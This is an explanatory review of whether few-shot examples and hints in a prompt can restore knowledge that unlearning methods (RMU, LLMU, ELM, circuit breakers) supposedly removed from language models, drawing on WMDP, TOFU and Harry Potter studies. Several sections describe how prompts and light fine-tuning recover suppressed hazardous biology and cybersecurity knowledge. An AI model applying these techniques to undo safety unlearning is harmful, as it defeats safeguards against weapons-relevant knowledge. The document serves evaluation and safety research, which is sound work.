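# Few-shot restoration of unlearned knowledge in language models as a black-box test

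## Unlearned models, never-trained models and few-shot prompts

Machine unlearning alters a trained model so that it behaves as though it had never been trained on some of its data. The idea arose from privacy concerns. Jang, Yoon and colleagues (2022), in *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models*, applied it to language models because people may have a right to have their personal data deleted, and retraining a large model for every request is too expensive. Researchers have since applied it to copyrighted novels and to knowledge that could help someone build a weapon.

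Models that have unlearned a subject and models never trained on it both answer badly on that subject, so an ordinary test may not distinguish them. But an unlearned model may still hold knowledge that ordinary questions don't elicit. Few-shot restoration would test for this without access to the model's internals. The tester puts a few solved examples in the prompt and checks whether the missing knowledge comes back.

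### Altering a model, or withholding the data

In pretraining, the first stage of making a language model, an algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers inside it, until the model is good at predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous body of text. This process also stores facts in the weights. An unlearned model is one that developers trained on a body of knowledge, called the target domain, and then altered so that it no longer shows that knowledge.

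Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, give the usual formal statement. Take a training corpus $D$ and, inside it, a forget set $D_f$. A training algorithm $A$ turns the whole corpus into a model $M$, and an unlearning procedure $U$ then modifies $M$. The ideal is

$$U(M, D_f) \approx A(D \setminus D_f),$$

which means that the modified model should be statistically close to the model that would have come out of training on everything except the forget set. Cost is the reason for not simply computing the right-hand side. Meta's Llama-2-7B took more than 184,000 hours of graphics-processor time to pretrain, according to Eldan and Russinovich (2023), in *Who's Harry Potter?*, whose own unlearning procedure took about one.

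Not all unlearning research aims for that ideal. In *Large Language Model Unlearning*, Yao, Xu and Liu (2023) try to move outputs on unwanted prompts as far as possible from the unwanted answers, and they count blank or nonsensical replies as a success. An outside tester can already distinguish a model that answers biology questions with white space from one that was never trained on biology.

A never-trained model is one trained on data that excludes the target domain. Pretraining filtering produces such a model by removing the material before training starts. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) treats filtering as a special case of choosing training data to shape what a model can do. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, used a classifier to find text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear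 weapons, and pretrained Anthropic models from scratch on the remainder. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, combined a list of suspect terms with a classifier that scores documents containing two or more of them, and pretrained models of 6.9 billion parameters on the filtered text. Retraining without the target data produces the same kind of model after the developer has already finished one, by discarding that model and training again on the reduced corpus.

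Because no filter is exact, O'Brien and colleagues chose to err towards removing too much, so a filtered model may also lack some harmless biology. It may still have been trained on some text about the forbidden subject, in documents the filter missed.

"Unlearned" and "never-trained" describe a model's history, not what its weights store. Knowledge is suppressed if the weights still store it but ordinary answers do not show it, and absent if the weights do not store it. A perfect unlearning method would remove the knowledge from the weights, and no prompt could then distinguish the unlearned model from a never-trained one. Xu and colleagues doubt that existing methods do this, and ask whether they erase information or only suppress it. A test for suppressed knowledge can therefore detect only incomplete unlearning.

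### How the unlearning methods work

Most unlearning methods train with a forget loss, which changes the model's behaviour on text from the target domain, and a retain loss, which preserves its behaviour on other text. They differ mainly in the forget loss.

Training lowers the loss $\ell = -\sum_t \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$, which is high when the model gives low probability to the tokens that actually come next. Jang and colleagues used gradient ascent to raise this loss on the passages they wanted the model to forget. With weights $\theta$ and step size $\lambda$, the update is $\theta \leftarrow \theta + \lambda \nabla_\theta \ell$, whereas ordinary training subtracts the gradient term. Eldan and Russinovich point out that if a passage from the Harry Potter novels has Harry introduce himself, penalizing the word "Harry" mostly damages the model's command of the phrase "my name is".

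Random-label training replaces the correct continuation with a random one. Yao and colleagues add this kind of loss to gradient ascent by pairing each unwanted prompt with a mismatched response. Later papers call the combined method LLMU.

Generic-text fine-tuning replaces the knowledge to be unlearned with something plausible. Fine-tuning is a short further round of training on a finished model. Eldan and Russinovich tried to estimate what a model never trained on the Harry Potter books would predict for each token in them. They had GPT-4 list about 1,500 expressions peculiar to the books, with generic equivalents such as "Mystic Academy" for "Hogwarts", and collected the original model's predictions on the text with these substitutions. They also trained a copy of the model further on the books and lowered the scores of tokens that this extra training had made more likely. Fine-tuning on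 the resulting labels produced the "Who's Harry Potter" model, which continues "Ron and Hermione went" with "to the park to play some basketball".

Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) changes a model's activations, the lists of numbers passed from layer to layer as a network processes text. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *The WMDP Benchmark*, along with a benchmark of hazardous knowledge. Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, describe its forget loss as the squared distance between the activations at one chosen layer and a fixed random vector scaled by a constant. Minimizing this loss makes that layer's activations on text from the target domain close to noise, while the retain loss keeps the activations on harmless text near their old values.

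*Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models* (Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues, 2024) introduces Erasure of Language Memory (ELM). The method uses the shift in a model's predictions when the text before a passage attributes it to an expert or to a novice. ELM multiplies the ordinary probability of each passage $x$ by $\left(P(x \mid \text{novice}) / P(x \mid \text{expert})\right)^{\eta}$, where $\eta$ sets the strength, and trains a small add-on to the early layers to match the result. It is also designed to keep the model fluent on the erased subject, which should make an ELM model harder to tell from a never-trained one than a model that produces gibberish would be.

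Circuit breaking began as a defence against harmful outputs in general. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) penalises the cosine similarity between the model's new and original activations on harmful text until the two are orthogonal. Unlike RMU, which pushes activations towards one random target, circuit breaking only pushes them away from their original direction. O'Brien and colleagues use it to suppress knowledge of dual-use biology.

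None of these objectives measures whether a fact remains in the weights. Each works on outputs or activations over a sample of text about the target domain, and only experiments can show whether the facts are also removed.

### The test beds

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, or WMDP, has about 4,000 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security. To avoid publishing dangerous material, Li and colleagues had experts write questions about its precursors, its components and closely related topics, then remove whatever looked sensitive. For unlearning, they supply two forget sets, one of biology papers and one of GitHub documents, and use Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles, as the retain set. They left chemistry out of their own unlearning experiments because they were unsure that the benefit justified the damage to general abilities. *Disentangling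 Forgetting from Utility* (November 2026) still uses much the same setup.

Each question offers four options, so blind guessing scores 25%, and papers on unlearning treat a score near 25% as success. Li and colleagues take whichever of the letters A to D has the highest probability, so every model answers every question. Doshi and Stickland allow for a model that gives no usable answer, and report its accuracy on the questions it does answer as a separate figure. Their overall score can therefore fall far below 25%, and a score of 5% indicates a model that has stopped answering. A never-trained model may score above 25%, since general knowledge of biology may be enough to rule out an option or two.

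TOFU, the Task of Fictitious Unlearning, gives up realism for control. Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 invent 200 authors with 20 question-and-answer pairs each, fine-tuned models on all of them, and set the task of removing 2, 10 or 20 authors. Because the authors are fictitious, a model could have learned about them only from this fine-tuning. Maini and colleagues also fine-tuned a "retain model" without the authors marked for removal, and they judge unlearning by comparing the unlearned model with this true never-trained counterpart.

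The comparison uses a truth ratio for each question, which is the average probability of several wrong answers divided by the probability of a reworded right one. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test then checks whether the unlearned model's ratios and the retain model's ratios could come from the same distribution. A high p-value means the test finds no difference. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls TOFU the de facto test bed for language-model unlearning. TOFU's weakness for present purposes is that the models learn its facts in five passes of fine-tuning, and facts learned that way may not behave like facts from pretraining.

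Eldan and Russinovich released their "Who's Harry Potter" model, a version of Llama-2-7B, so other researchers can test it. Their "Familiarity" score is GPT-4's grade for the model's completions of Potter-related prompts. There is no Llama-2 pretrained without the books, so experimenters compare the altered model with the original. They can learn how much Potter knowledge a prompt restores, but not how the same prompt would affect a model that never had that knowledge.

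### Few-shot prompts and black-box access

A few-shot prompt places a few solved examples before the question. Suppose a model's training data included a guidebook to an invented island called Tarn Vela, and the developer later unlearned the guidebook. A tester asks what year the island's lighthouse opened and gets a wrong year. The tester then repeats the question after three solved examples: the harbour town is Osk, the local cheese comes from goats, and the ferry sails on Tuesdays. This is a 3-shot prompt. A k-shot prompt has k examples, and a zero-shot prompt has none.

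The year of the lighthouse is a held-out fact because it neither appears in the examples nor follows from them. If the tester had asked for the name of the town with the harbour, a right answer would have shown only that the model can copy from the examples. A hint is less specific than an example. It might say that the answer belongs with the island's coastal buildings, which indicates the topic without giving the year.

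Restoration is a rise in target-domain performance that the prompt alone causes, with the weights unchanged. The literature uses similar terms for tests that do change the weights. In *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*, Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024) run one test that adds text to the prompt, which they call in-context relearning, and another that fine-tunes the model on passages from the books. Fine-tuning can put knowledge into the weights, so recovery after it is weaker evidence that the knowledge was there all along.

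Black-box access, which customers of commercial models have, is the ability to send prompts and read outputs without seeing or changing the weights. Li and colleagues assume that such users may see the model's scores for candidate tokens as well as its text, but not its activations, which rules out methods that look for knowledge inside the network. Doshi and Stickland designed most of their tests for black-box access. One test puts five answered questions from MMLU, a general exam benchmark, before the real question to encourage the model to answer at all. Unlike the examples about Tarn Vela, these don't have to relate to the target domain.

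### The hypothesis

Outsiders want such a test because they cannot check developers' claims about training data. According to Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons?* (2025), OpenAI said it had filtered hazardous biosecurity material out of the pretraining data for its open-weights model, and hinted at some filtering for GPT-4o. Anyone can download and examine an open-weights model, but not its training corpus. OpenAI keeps GPT-4o's weights private. Stella Biderman, who worked on the filtered models with O'Brien and colleagues, told Fortune that the companies are "incredibly secretive" about such things. A model's failure on biosecurity questions is equally consistent with filtered training data and last-minute unlearning.

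The hypothesis is that a few examples from the target domain should quickly raise performance on held-out facts if the knowledge is only suppressed, but should not raise it if the knowledge is absent. Lynch and colleagues come closest to stating this idea. They put general Harry Potter context into the prompt, hoping to bring back suppressed knowledge that the context did not contain.

The claim about absent knowledge is simple to justify, because a model can produce a fact only by luck if the fact is in neither its weights nor the prompt and can't be inferred from them. The claim about suppressed knowledge has to be tested, because it assumes that the examples bypass whatever the unlearning did, and nothing in the forget losses guarantees this. Unlearning on plain passages of text might have little effect on a prompt that looks like an exam paper, or it might have just as much effect as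 it does on plain passages.

A tester must also infer from a model's behaviour whether its weights still hold the knowledge, which is harder than the hypothesis implies. If performance stays flat as examples are added, the knowledge may be absent or firmly suppressed. If performance rises, the knowledge may have been suppressed, or the examples may only have taught the model to reply with a letter from A to D. A rise is evidence of suppressed knowledge only where the prompt could not have produced it in some other way.

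## What examples and hints in a prompt can supply

Three solved questions about Tarn Vela give a model three facts, show it what an answer should look like, and establish that the topic is the island in the guidebook. They are also evidence about what kind of text the model is continuing, and enough of that evidence might cancel the effect of unlearning. The three facts may help the model infer others. In a multiple-choice test, the examples may also reveal a habit of the question writer, such as making the right option the longest.

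Of these five effects, format, new content and shortcuts can raise the score of a model whose weights hold nothing about the island. The other two, a topic cue and a change in the inferred task, mostly bring out what the weights already hold. Researchers have separated several of these effects experimentally, though usually in ordinary models rather than unlearned ones.

### The answer format

Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, tested how much the examples in a prompt need to be correct. They gave 12 models, the largest of them the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, classification and multiple-choice tasks with 16 examples in each prompt. Replacing the right answers in the examples with random ones lowered performance by only 0 to 5 percentage points in nearly all the models, and by 1.7 on average in the multiple-choice tasks. Most models still did much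 better with these examples than with none.

Other changes lowered performance more. Replacing the example questions with random sentences lowered it by 3 to 16 points in most set-ups. Replacing the possible answers with random English words lowered it by 5 to 16 points in models that predict the answer directly from the question. Examples that did not pair questions with answers worked about as well as no examples, or worse. Most of the gain evidently came from the layout, the set of possible answers and the general kind of text. Performance rose little after the first eight examples.

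Both an unlearned and a never-trained model can use that information, but the unlearned model may need it more. Doshi and Stickland show unlearned models giving nonsensical output to questions on the target domain, and a model that has stopped answering may score only 5%. Examples that get it to reply with a letter every time could raise its score to 25% by guessing alone, while the score of a never-trained model that already replies with letters would stay the same. The difference in improvement would then reflect damage to the unlearned model's output rather than stored knowledge.

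### The topic

A model learns many facts about the same thing in pretraining, so a prompt has to indicate which of them the tester wants. *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers* (Huang, Nichani and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a prompt that pairs Albert Einstein with Germany and Isaac Newton with England, then stops after Marie Curie. The two pairs indicate that the tester wants Curie's nationality, but nothing in the prompt reveals it.

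A fact is a triplet of a subject $s$, a relation $r$ and an answer $a = r(s)$. The prompt lists $s_1, r(s_1), s_2, r(s_2), s_3$, and the model must infer $r$ and then retrieve $r(s_3)$ from its weights. Huang and colleagues assume that two pairs are enough to identify the relation. They studied a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, with only one layer. They built its memory of facts by hand, froze it, and trained only the attention, which sets how much each token in the prompt contributes to the next prediction. Eight training sequences were often enough for high accuracy, far fewer than needed to show the model every fact.

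So a model may need little training to look up stored facts from examples, at least in this simple setting, where the training also supplied the name of the relation as an intermediate step. A model that had not stored the relevant fact about Curie could still identify the relation, but it would have no answer to retrieve.

Even when a model has stored facts, examples in the prompt may not retrieve them. In *Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers*, Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues (2026) trained a two-layer transformer on 256 invented subjects with eight attributes each. In the training text, a run of filler tokens came before each attribute, and the statistics of the run depended on the type of attribute that followed, much as "is in" tends to come before a place. The model learned the facts and could produce them after such a run, but its accuracy was near zero when the prompt held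 only pairs of subject and attribute, without the filler.

Vasudeva and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on bare pairs for half of the subjects, and it answered correctly for the other half, whose attributes it had seen only in pretraining. The weights already contained the facts, but examples alone had failed to elicit them. Much larger models do better with bare examples. GPT-3, for instance, completes a similar prompt about Curie with "Polish". When examples fail, a sentence that names the topic might still work.

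A topic cue should therefore help an unlearned model if unlearning left the fact in place. In a model never trained on the fact, the cue can bring out only related knowledge, which may rule out one or two answer options.

### The inferred task

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, treat the prompt as evidence about a hidden variable. To predict the next word during pretraining, a model has to infer what sort of document it is processing, such as a short biography. On their account it does the same with a list of solved examples. For a finite set of tasks $T$, examples $E_k = (e_1, \dots, e_k)$, a question $q$ and an answer $y$, the idea comes to

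$$p(y \mid E_k, q) = \sum_T p(y \mid q, T)\, p(T \mid E_k), \qquad p(T \mid E_k) \propto p(T) \prod_{i=1}^{k} p(e_i \mid T).$$

The prior $p(T)$ is the weight the model gives each task before any examples. Each example multiplies that weight by the example's probability under the task. This simplified version treats the examples as independent and ignores the evidence in the question itself. Xie and colleagues proved that, as examples accumulate, the weight of every wrong task shrinks towards zero. The proof requires each example to carry more information about the task than the prompt loses through the unnatural joins between examples.

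Examples can only shift weight among tasks the model learned in pretraining. Xie and colleagues trained small models on artificial text from five sources, then prompted them with examples from five others, and in-context learning failed. A never-trained model has usually learned the relevant task, because it can answer exam questions about islands in general. But it lacks the particular facts, so $p(y \mid q, T)$ is no better than a guess even when the model has identified the right task.

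Unlearning could lower the prior of the task "answer from the guidebook", or it could corrupt the answers that the model gives within that task. Examples can raise the task's weight again, but they cannot correct those answers.

Some invented numbers make the difference visible. Let $G$ be the task of answering from the Tarn Vela guidebook and $N$ the task of answering as though the guidebook did not exist. Suppose that unlearning has cut the prior of $G$ to 1%, and that each solved example is four times as probable under $G$ as under $N$. On four-option questions the model is right 85% of the time under $G$ and 25% under $N$. After $k$ examples the odds on $G$ are $4^k$ to 99, so

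$$p(G \mid E_k) = \frac{4^k}{4^k + 99}, \qquad \text{accuracy} = 0.25 + 0.60\; p(G \mid E_k).$$

| Examples in the prompt | Probability of $G$ | Unlearned model's accuracy | Never-trained model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 25.6% | 25% |
| 1 | 3.9% | 27.3% | 25% |
| 2 | 13.9% | 33.3% | 25% |
| 3 | 39.3% | 48.6% | 25% |
| 4 | 72.1% | 68.3% | 25% |
| 5 | 91.2% | 79.7% | 25% |
| 8 | 99.8% | 84.9% | 25% |

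The never-trained model's score stays flat however strongly the examples favour $G$, because its accuracy under $G$ is also 25%.

Small changes to the assumptions would change this result. If unlearning had damaged the facts as well, so that the model was right only 30% of the time under $G$, no number of examples would raise its accuracy above 30%. If unlearning had made the examples less probable under $G$, so that each was only 1.2 times as probable as under $N$, the model would need 26 examples instead of four before $G$ became the more likely task. Gradient ascent on the guidebook's text might well have this second effect, since the examples restate the guidebook.

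Repeated evidence may also count for less each time. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, write the log-odds of a task after $k$ examples as

$$\log \frac{p(T \mid E_k)}{1 - p(T \mid E_k)} = b + \gamma k^{1-\alpha},$$

where $b$ is the log prior odds, $\gamma$ is the strength of the evidence and $\alpha$ discounts later examples. In the Tarn Vela case, $b = -\log 99$ and $\gamma = \log 4$. With $\alpha = 0$ the fourth example tips the balance, and with $\alpha = 0.5$ it takes the eleventh. A tester who stopped at five would have seen only a partial rise.

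Bigelow and colleagues tested their formula, with an added term for direct changes to the activations, mainly on Meta's open-weights model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They gave it up to 128 examples of answers in character, such as a narcissist or a moral nihilist. The model's behaviour followed the predicted S-shaped curve, and the formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with held-out results. This is good evidence that examples can overturn a low prior, but weaker evidence about recalling facts, because a model can play a narcissist without retrieving a particular date.

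Whether later training changes a model's prior or its knowledge seems to depend on the amount of training. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, trained small models on text from five artificial sources, fine-tuned them on one source, and fitted a Bayesian curve to the results. Light fine-tuning moved the fitted priors strongly towards that source but barely changed the models' knowledge of each source. Heavier fine-tuning changed that knowledge too. So did direct preference optimization, which trains a model to prefer one text over another, and it affected more of the models' knowledge than ordinary fine-tuning did. Many unlearning methods also train directly against unwanted text, so they may be harder to reverse than light fine-tuning.

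Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, found a similar lag. They pretrained transformers on sequences from an artificial grammar, then fine-tuned them on sequences that used only some of its rules. The models soon stopped producing the deleted rules. They could still interpret those rules earlier in a sequence, and lost that ability only after orders of magnitude more fine-tuning. A transformer pretrained on two languages and fine-tuned on one behaved similarly. Luo and colleagues cite Kotha and colleagues (2024) among earlier work showing that worse outputs do not imply that the underlying information is lost.

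One of their measurements counts against restoration by prompting, though. When a sequence consisted entirely of deleted rules and the next token required another, the models' predictions got worse throughout fine-tuning. These sequences were at most 16 tokens long, so a longer run of examples might still have worked.

*Unveiling and Addressing Pseudo Forgetting in Large Language Models* (2024) examined questions that a model had answered correctly at first but got wrong after training on later tasks. In one case, the model had to judge how two sentences were related and answered "Health and Wellness", a label from the task it had learned most recently. Adding meaningless suffixes to the instructions recovered about 90% of the sampled cases, so the model still had the ability but was applying the wrong task. A gain after three solved examples may therefore have nothing to do with their content.

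There are also reasons not to take the Bayesian formula literally. Arora and colleagues found that non-Bayesian curves fit about as well, and they do not claim to show that language models are Bayesian. *AutoElicit* (2024) cites evidence that language models violate the martingale property, a consistency condition that Bayesian predictions must meet when the order of the data carries no information. The formula also gives the same result for any order of the examples, but Xie and colleagues found that reordering the same four examples changed accuracy by 10 to 40 points. A tester who uses only one order could mistake an effect of example order for restoration.

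Lifting a suppression in this way should help an unlearned model but not one that was never trained on the material. This effect would separate the two models more cleanly than any other, though it depends on how the unlearning worked.

### New content

Examples can also teach a model an unfamiliar task. In *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023) separated this ability from recognising a familiar task, using 16 classification datasets and three families of models. They isolated recognition by giving the examples random labels, as Min and colleagues had. They isolated learning by keeping the pairing correct but replacing the meaningful labels with arbitrary ones, so that "positive" might become 0 and "negative" 1. A model can learn what these labels mean only from the prompt.

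With random labels, accuracy stayed roughly the same regardless of model size or the number of examples in the prompt. Even the smallest version of GPT-3 beat chance by about 10 points with eight examples. With arbitrary labels, extra examples helped small models little, but large models kept improving, and with 16 examples two of the largest did as well as they had with ordinary labels. Current models are far more capable than those of 2023, so they probably learn even more from a prompt.

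A restoration curve that keeps climbing well past the first few examples is therefore ambiguous. The examples could be slowly overcoming a low prior, as in the Tarn Vela table, or teaching the model the material, which also works in a model never trained on it. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024) found in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning* that recognising tasks and learning them compete during pretraining, and that stronger competition goes with worse in-context learning. As a result, two models may respond differently to the same examples for reasons unrelated to the target domain.

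Pan and colleagues' models learned a labelling rule that applies to every new item. Isolated facts do not transfer this way, so knowing the cheese of Tarn Vela does not help a model work out the age of its lighthouse. But facts in a real subject are connected. An example stating that the island had no electricity before 1950 helps both an unlearned model and a never-trained one answer a question about when its cinema opened, so the opening date is no longer strictly a held-out fact. In the extreme case, a passage in the prompt contains the answer. A careful test has to split the facts so that no example gives away the answer to a test question.

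### Shortcuts in the answer options

Multiple-choice questions often contain clues to their answers, including the biology questions in WMDP. According to *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024), the longest option is correct in 42% of these questions, compared with the 25% expected by chance. Options such as "All of the above" are also correct most of the time. In the same paper's tests, gemma-2b-it, a small Google model, answered 172 questions correctly in all 24 possible orders of the options. For 39 of these, it still chose correctly in every order when the prompt left out the question.

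Solved examples could make such patterns easier to follow, especially if the longest option is right in several of them. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) reports that a small model fine-tuned to pick the right answer from the options alone, without the questions, reached high accuracy on popular benchmarks. A few examples in a prompt would convey less than fine-tuning does, but they could convey some of the same patterns to a model with any training history.

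*Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) reports that models which reason before answering sometimes infer a missing question from the options and then solve it, so a correct answer without the question doesn't always come from a shortcut. To detect shortcuts, *BenchMarker* (2026) has models answer from the options alone and then guess the question. It marks an item as having a shortcut if the answer is right but the guess is wrong. *BenchMarker* also notes that people with partial knowledge can exploit such shortcuts. A never-trained model with good general biology knowledge is in much the same position, so shortcuts may help it more than they help an unlearned model that has also lost its general biology knowledge.

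In cloze scoring, the tester appends each option to the question separately and scores it by its probability, so the model never sees the alternatives and cannot compare them (*Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, 2026). This does not work for every question, since an option such as "Both A and B" means nothing by itself. O'Brien and colleagues had OpenAI's o3 model sort the WMDP biology questions by whether they could be answered without their options.

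### Which prompts produce which effects

Comparing prompts can separate effects that a single prompt combines. Examples from another domain supply little besides the format, so they show how much of a gain comes from getting the model to answer in the right form. If examples from the target domain help more, the extra gain must come from the topic, the inferred task, new content or shortcuts specific to the benchmark. Giving those examples random answers removes much of the new content, so any remaining gain is more likely to reflect the model's own knowledge.

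A topic summary names the subject without showing how to answer, but it may state facts relevant to the test. A keyword hint adds much less, but it can give the answer away if it shares a word with one of the options. The table's row for keyword hints is the least certain because it extrapolates from the explicit cues in Vasudeva and colleagues' experiment, which were not keywords. The target-domain examples in the table concern facts other than the ones being tested.

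| Prompt | Answer format | Topic | Inferred task | New content | Option shortcuts | Model that should gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples from another domain | Yes | No | Possibly, as any change to the prompt might | No | Yes, if both sets of questions share the same habits | Both, but more if unlearning broke the model's output |
| Held-out examples from the target domain | Yes | Yes | Yes, if unlearning mainly lowered the prior | Some, where facts are connected | Yes | Both; a larger gain in the unlearned model suggests suppressed knowledge once format is ruled out |
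| Topic summary | No | Yes | Possibly | Often a good deal | Only if its wording matches an option | Both |
| Keyword hint | No | Yes | Weakly | Little | Only if its wording matches an option | Mainly the unlearned model, if the fact is still in its weights |

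## How much examples and hints restore in unlearned models

Researchers usually report that adding examples, background text or hints to the prompt raises an unlearned model's score on the target domain. The gains range from nothing to almost everything the model had lost, but the largest gains are not always the best evidence of restored knowledge. A score can double because the model has started replying in the right format, and a hint can help the original model nearly as much as the unlearned one. To judge how much knowledge a prompt restored, readers need to know how often the model answered at all and how the same prompt affected a model with nothing to restore, such as the original.

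### Background text about Harry Potter

Lynch and colleagues tested the "Who's Harry Potter" model by putting either the first few lines of the first novel or a summary of the series before each test prompt. GPT-4 wrote one-paragraph and three-paragraph versions of the summary, and the researchers tried to keep the answers to the test prompts out of both.

They measured the result with Eldan and Russinovich's Familiarity score. The model reads the opening of a Potter-like scene and continues it for 20 tokens, and GPT-4 grades the continuation from 0 to 3. A grade of 3 means that the continuation contains a name or detail unique to the books that was not in the prompt. A grade of 2 means that it contains something typical of the books' themes, such as wizards. If $n_3$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of continuations with those grades, out of $n$, then

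$$\text{Familiarity} = \frac{n_3 + 0.2\,n_2}{n}.$$

Without added context, the unlearned model scored 0.09, which is 77% below the original Llama-2 model and implies a score of about 0.39 for the original. Both the opening lines and the summaries raised the unlearned model's score and narrowed its percentage gap to the original model with the same context, although the original still scored higher.

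Some of this gain may come from copying. The grader is supposed to ignore names already in the prompt, but the summaries mention Hogwarts and Voldemort, and the longer one adds Dumbledore and Muggles. Unless the grader was given the summary as well as the test prompt, a continuation that copied "Dumbledore" would get full marks. Copying could also narrow the relative gap between the models. If it added 0.10 to both scores, the unlearned model would reach 0.19 and the original 0.49, and the gap would shrink from 77% to 61% without either model recalling anything new.

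The same paper contains better evidence of suppressed knowledge, which involves no added context. Lynch and colleagues suspected that Familiarity overstated the unlearning, since a high score requires the Potter vocabulary that the model had learned to avoid, so they used GPT-4 to write 1,239 trivia questions. When the models only had to choose between two answers, the unlearned model came much closer to the original, and on short-answer questions it did slightly better. Asking trivia questions instead of having the model continue a story was enough to bring out much of what it knew.

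### Getting the model to answer

Doshi and Stickland used examples from subjects unrelated to the target domain. They tested Zephyr-7B-beta and Llama-3-8B-Instruct after unlearning with LLMU or RMU. The target was either a WMDP subject or biology in general. For general biology, the training text came from Wikipedia and the test questions from the biology subjects in MMLU. The researchers accepted an unlearned model once it scored below 20% on the target questions and still did reasonably well elsewhere. Since guessing scores about 25%, this rule favoured models that often gave no usable answer.

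The accuracy reported for each model is the best across many prompts, including ones with five solved questions from various MMLU subjects, translations of the question and rewordings of it. The largest relative rise was 1,750%, for Llama with LLMU on cybersecurity, where accuracy went from 1.0% to 17.8%, which is still worse than guessing.

Because they also reported accuracy on the questions that each model did answer, it is possible to separate two causes of a gain:

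$$\text{accuracy} = \text{share answered} \times \text{accuracy when answering}.$$

The table gives the share answered, which is the first figure divided by the last, for every case in which five solved examples were the best prompt. The shares are approximate because the biology scores are averages over several subjects.

| Model, method and target | Subject of the five examples | Share answered | Accuracy when answering | Overall accuracy |
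|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr, LLMU, general biology | High-school physics | 16% → 48% | 47.2% → 53.5% | 7.4% → 25.9% |
| Llama, LLMU, general biology | College chemistry | 20% → 62% | 57.2% → 64.3% | 11.7% → 39.6% |
| Llama, RMU, general biology | Jurisprudence | 40% → 89% | 34.2% → 42.4% | 13.6% → 37.6% |
| Llama, RMU, WMDP biology | Elementary mathematics | 36% → 70% | 29.6% → 30.4% | 10.8% → 21.3% |
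| Zephyr, RMU, WMDP cybersecurity | Professional law | 27% → 65% | 39.8% → 37.3% | 10.6% → 24.1% |

In every row, overall accuracy roughly doubled or more, mostly because the model answered more often. The quality of the answers determines what this implies about the model's knowledge.

Llama with LLMU more than tripled its score on general biology, gaining 28 points. Roughly 23 of those points can be explained by the model answering more often, because that alone would have raised the score to about 35% if its accuracy when answering had stayed at 57.2%. With the examples, the model was right 64.3% of the time when it answered, compared with 25% for guessing and 69.6% for the original Llama. Five chemistry questions could hardly have taught it that much biology, so the knowledge must have come from the weights.

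Even with every unanswered question counted as wrong, the model got 39.6% right, well above what guessing on the whole test would yield, so answering only the easy questions does not fully explain its accuracy. If its earlier answers did not change, it was right on about 68% of the questions it newly answered. Some of those questions concern nutrition or ageing, where a model never trained on biology texts might also do fairly well. Still, the altered model was nearly as accurate as the original on the questions it answered. The examples brought out this knowledge mainly by getting the model to reply. A tester who measured accuracy on only the answered questions would have seen signs of the knowledge before adding any examples.

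Llama with RMU also nearly doubled its score on WMDP biology, but it showed no sign of recall. It answered about twice as many questions, and its accuracy on the questions it answered barely changed, from 29.6% to 30.4%. It got about 31% of the newly answered questions right, only slightly better than guessing. If it had answered every question with similar accuracy, it would have scored about 30%, compared with 71.0% for the original model.

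However, when Doshi and Stickland fine-tuned the same model on ordinary web text, its accuracy rose to 72.0%. That text is unlikely to have taught the model the answers to specialist questions on biosecurity, so the weights must have held them all along. A restoration test with the mathematics examples would therefore have missed knowledge that the model still had.

The other rows fall between these cases. Zephyr with LLMU was right on more than half of the questions it answered, although its overall accuracy of 25.9% looks like guessing. Llama with RMU on general biology answered nearly nine questions in ten and got 42.4% of them right, which suggests that it recovered some, but far from all, of the original model's knowledge.

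All these figures are also the best of many attempts, so they overstate what a tester would get from a single prompt. The best results came from examples in physics, chemistry, jurisprudence, mathematics and law. Apart from chemistry, these subjects have little to do with the targets, as one would expect if the examples mostly taught the model to answer with a letter.

### When every model has to answer

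Pan and Wang (2026) later used the same two base models in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction*. They avoided the problem of missing answers by scoring models as Li and colleagues had, from the probabilities of the four answer letters, so a model could not raise its accuracy just by answering more often. Besides RMU, they tested gradient ascent and negative preference optimization (NPO), which treats text from the target domain as the losing response in preference training.

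They placed the same five solved examples before every WMDP biology question and varied the examples' topic and format. The examples came from either WMDP biology or the sociology questions in MMLU, and appeared as either multiple-choice questions or open questions with the answer written out. The table gives accuracy in percent. The gradient-ascent and NPO models were trained with a retain loss that kept their predictions on other text close to the original model's.

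| Model | No examples | WMDP, multiple choice | WMDP, open | Sociology, multiple choice | Sociology, open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, original | 67.3 | 73.8 | 74.3 | 69.1 | 71.3 |
| Llama, gradient ascent | 26.5 | 34.7 | 29.1 | 32.1 | 29.4 |
| Llama, NPO | 25.8 | 37.6 | 26.4 | 33.6 | 28.6 |
| Llama, RMU | 27.2 | 24.7 | 24.7 | 28.4 | 27.8 |
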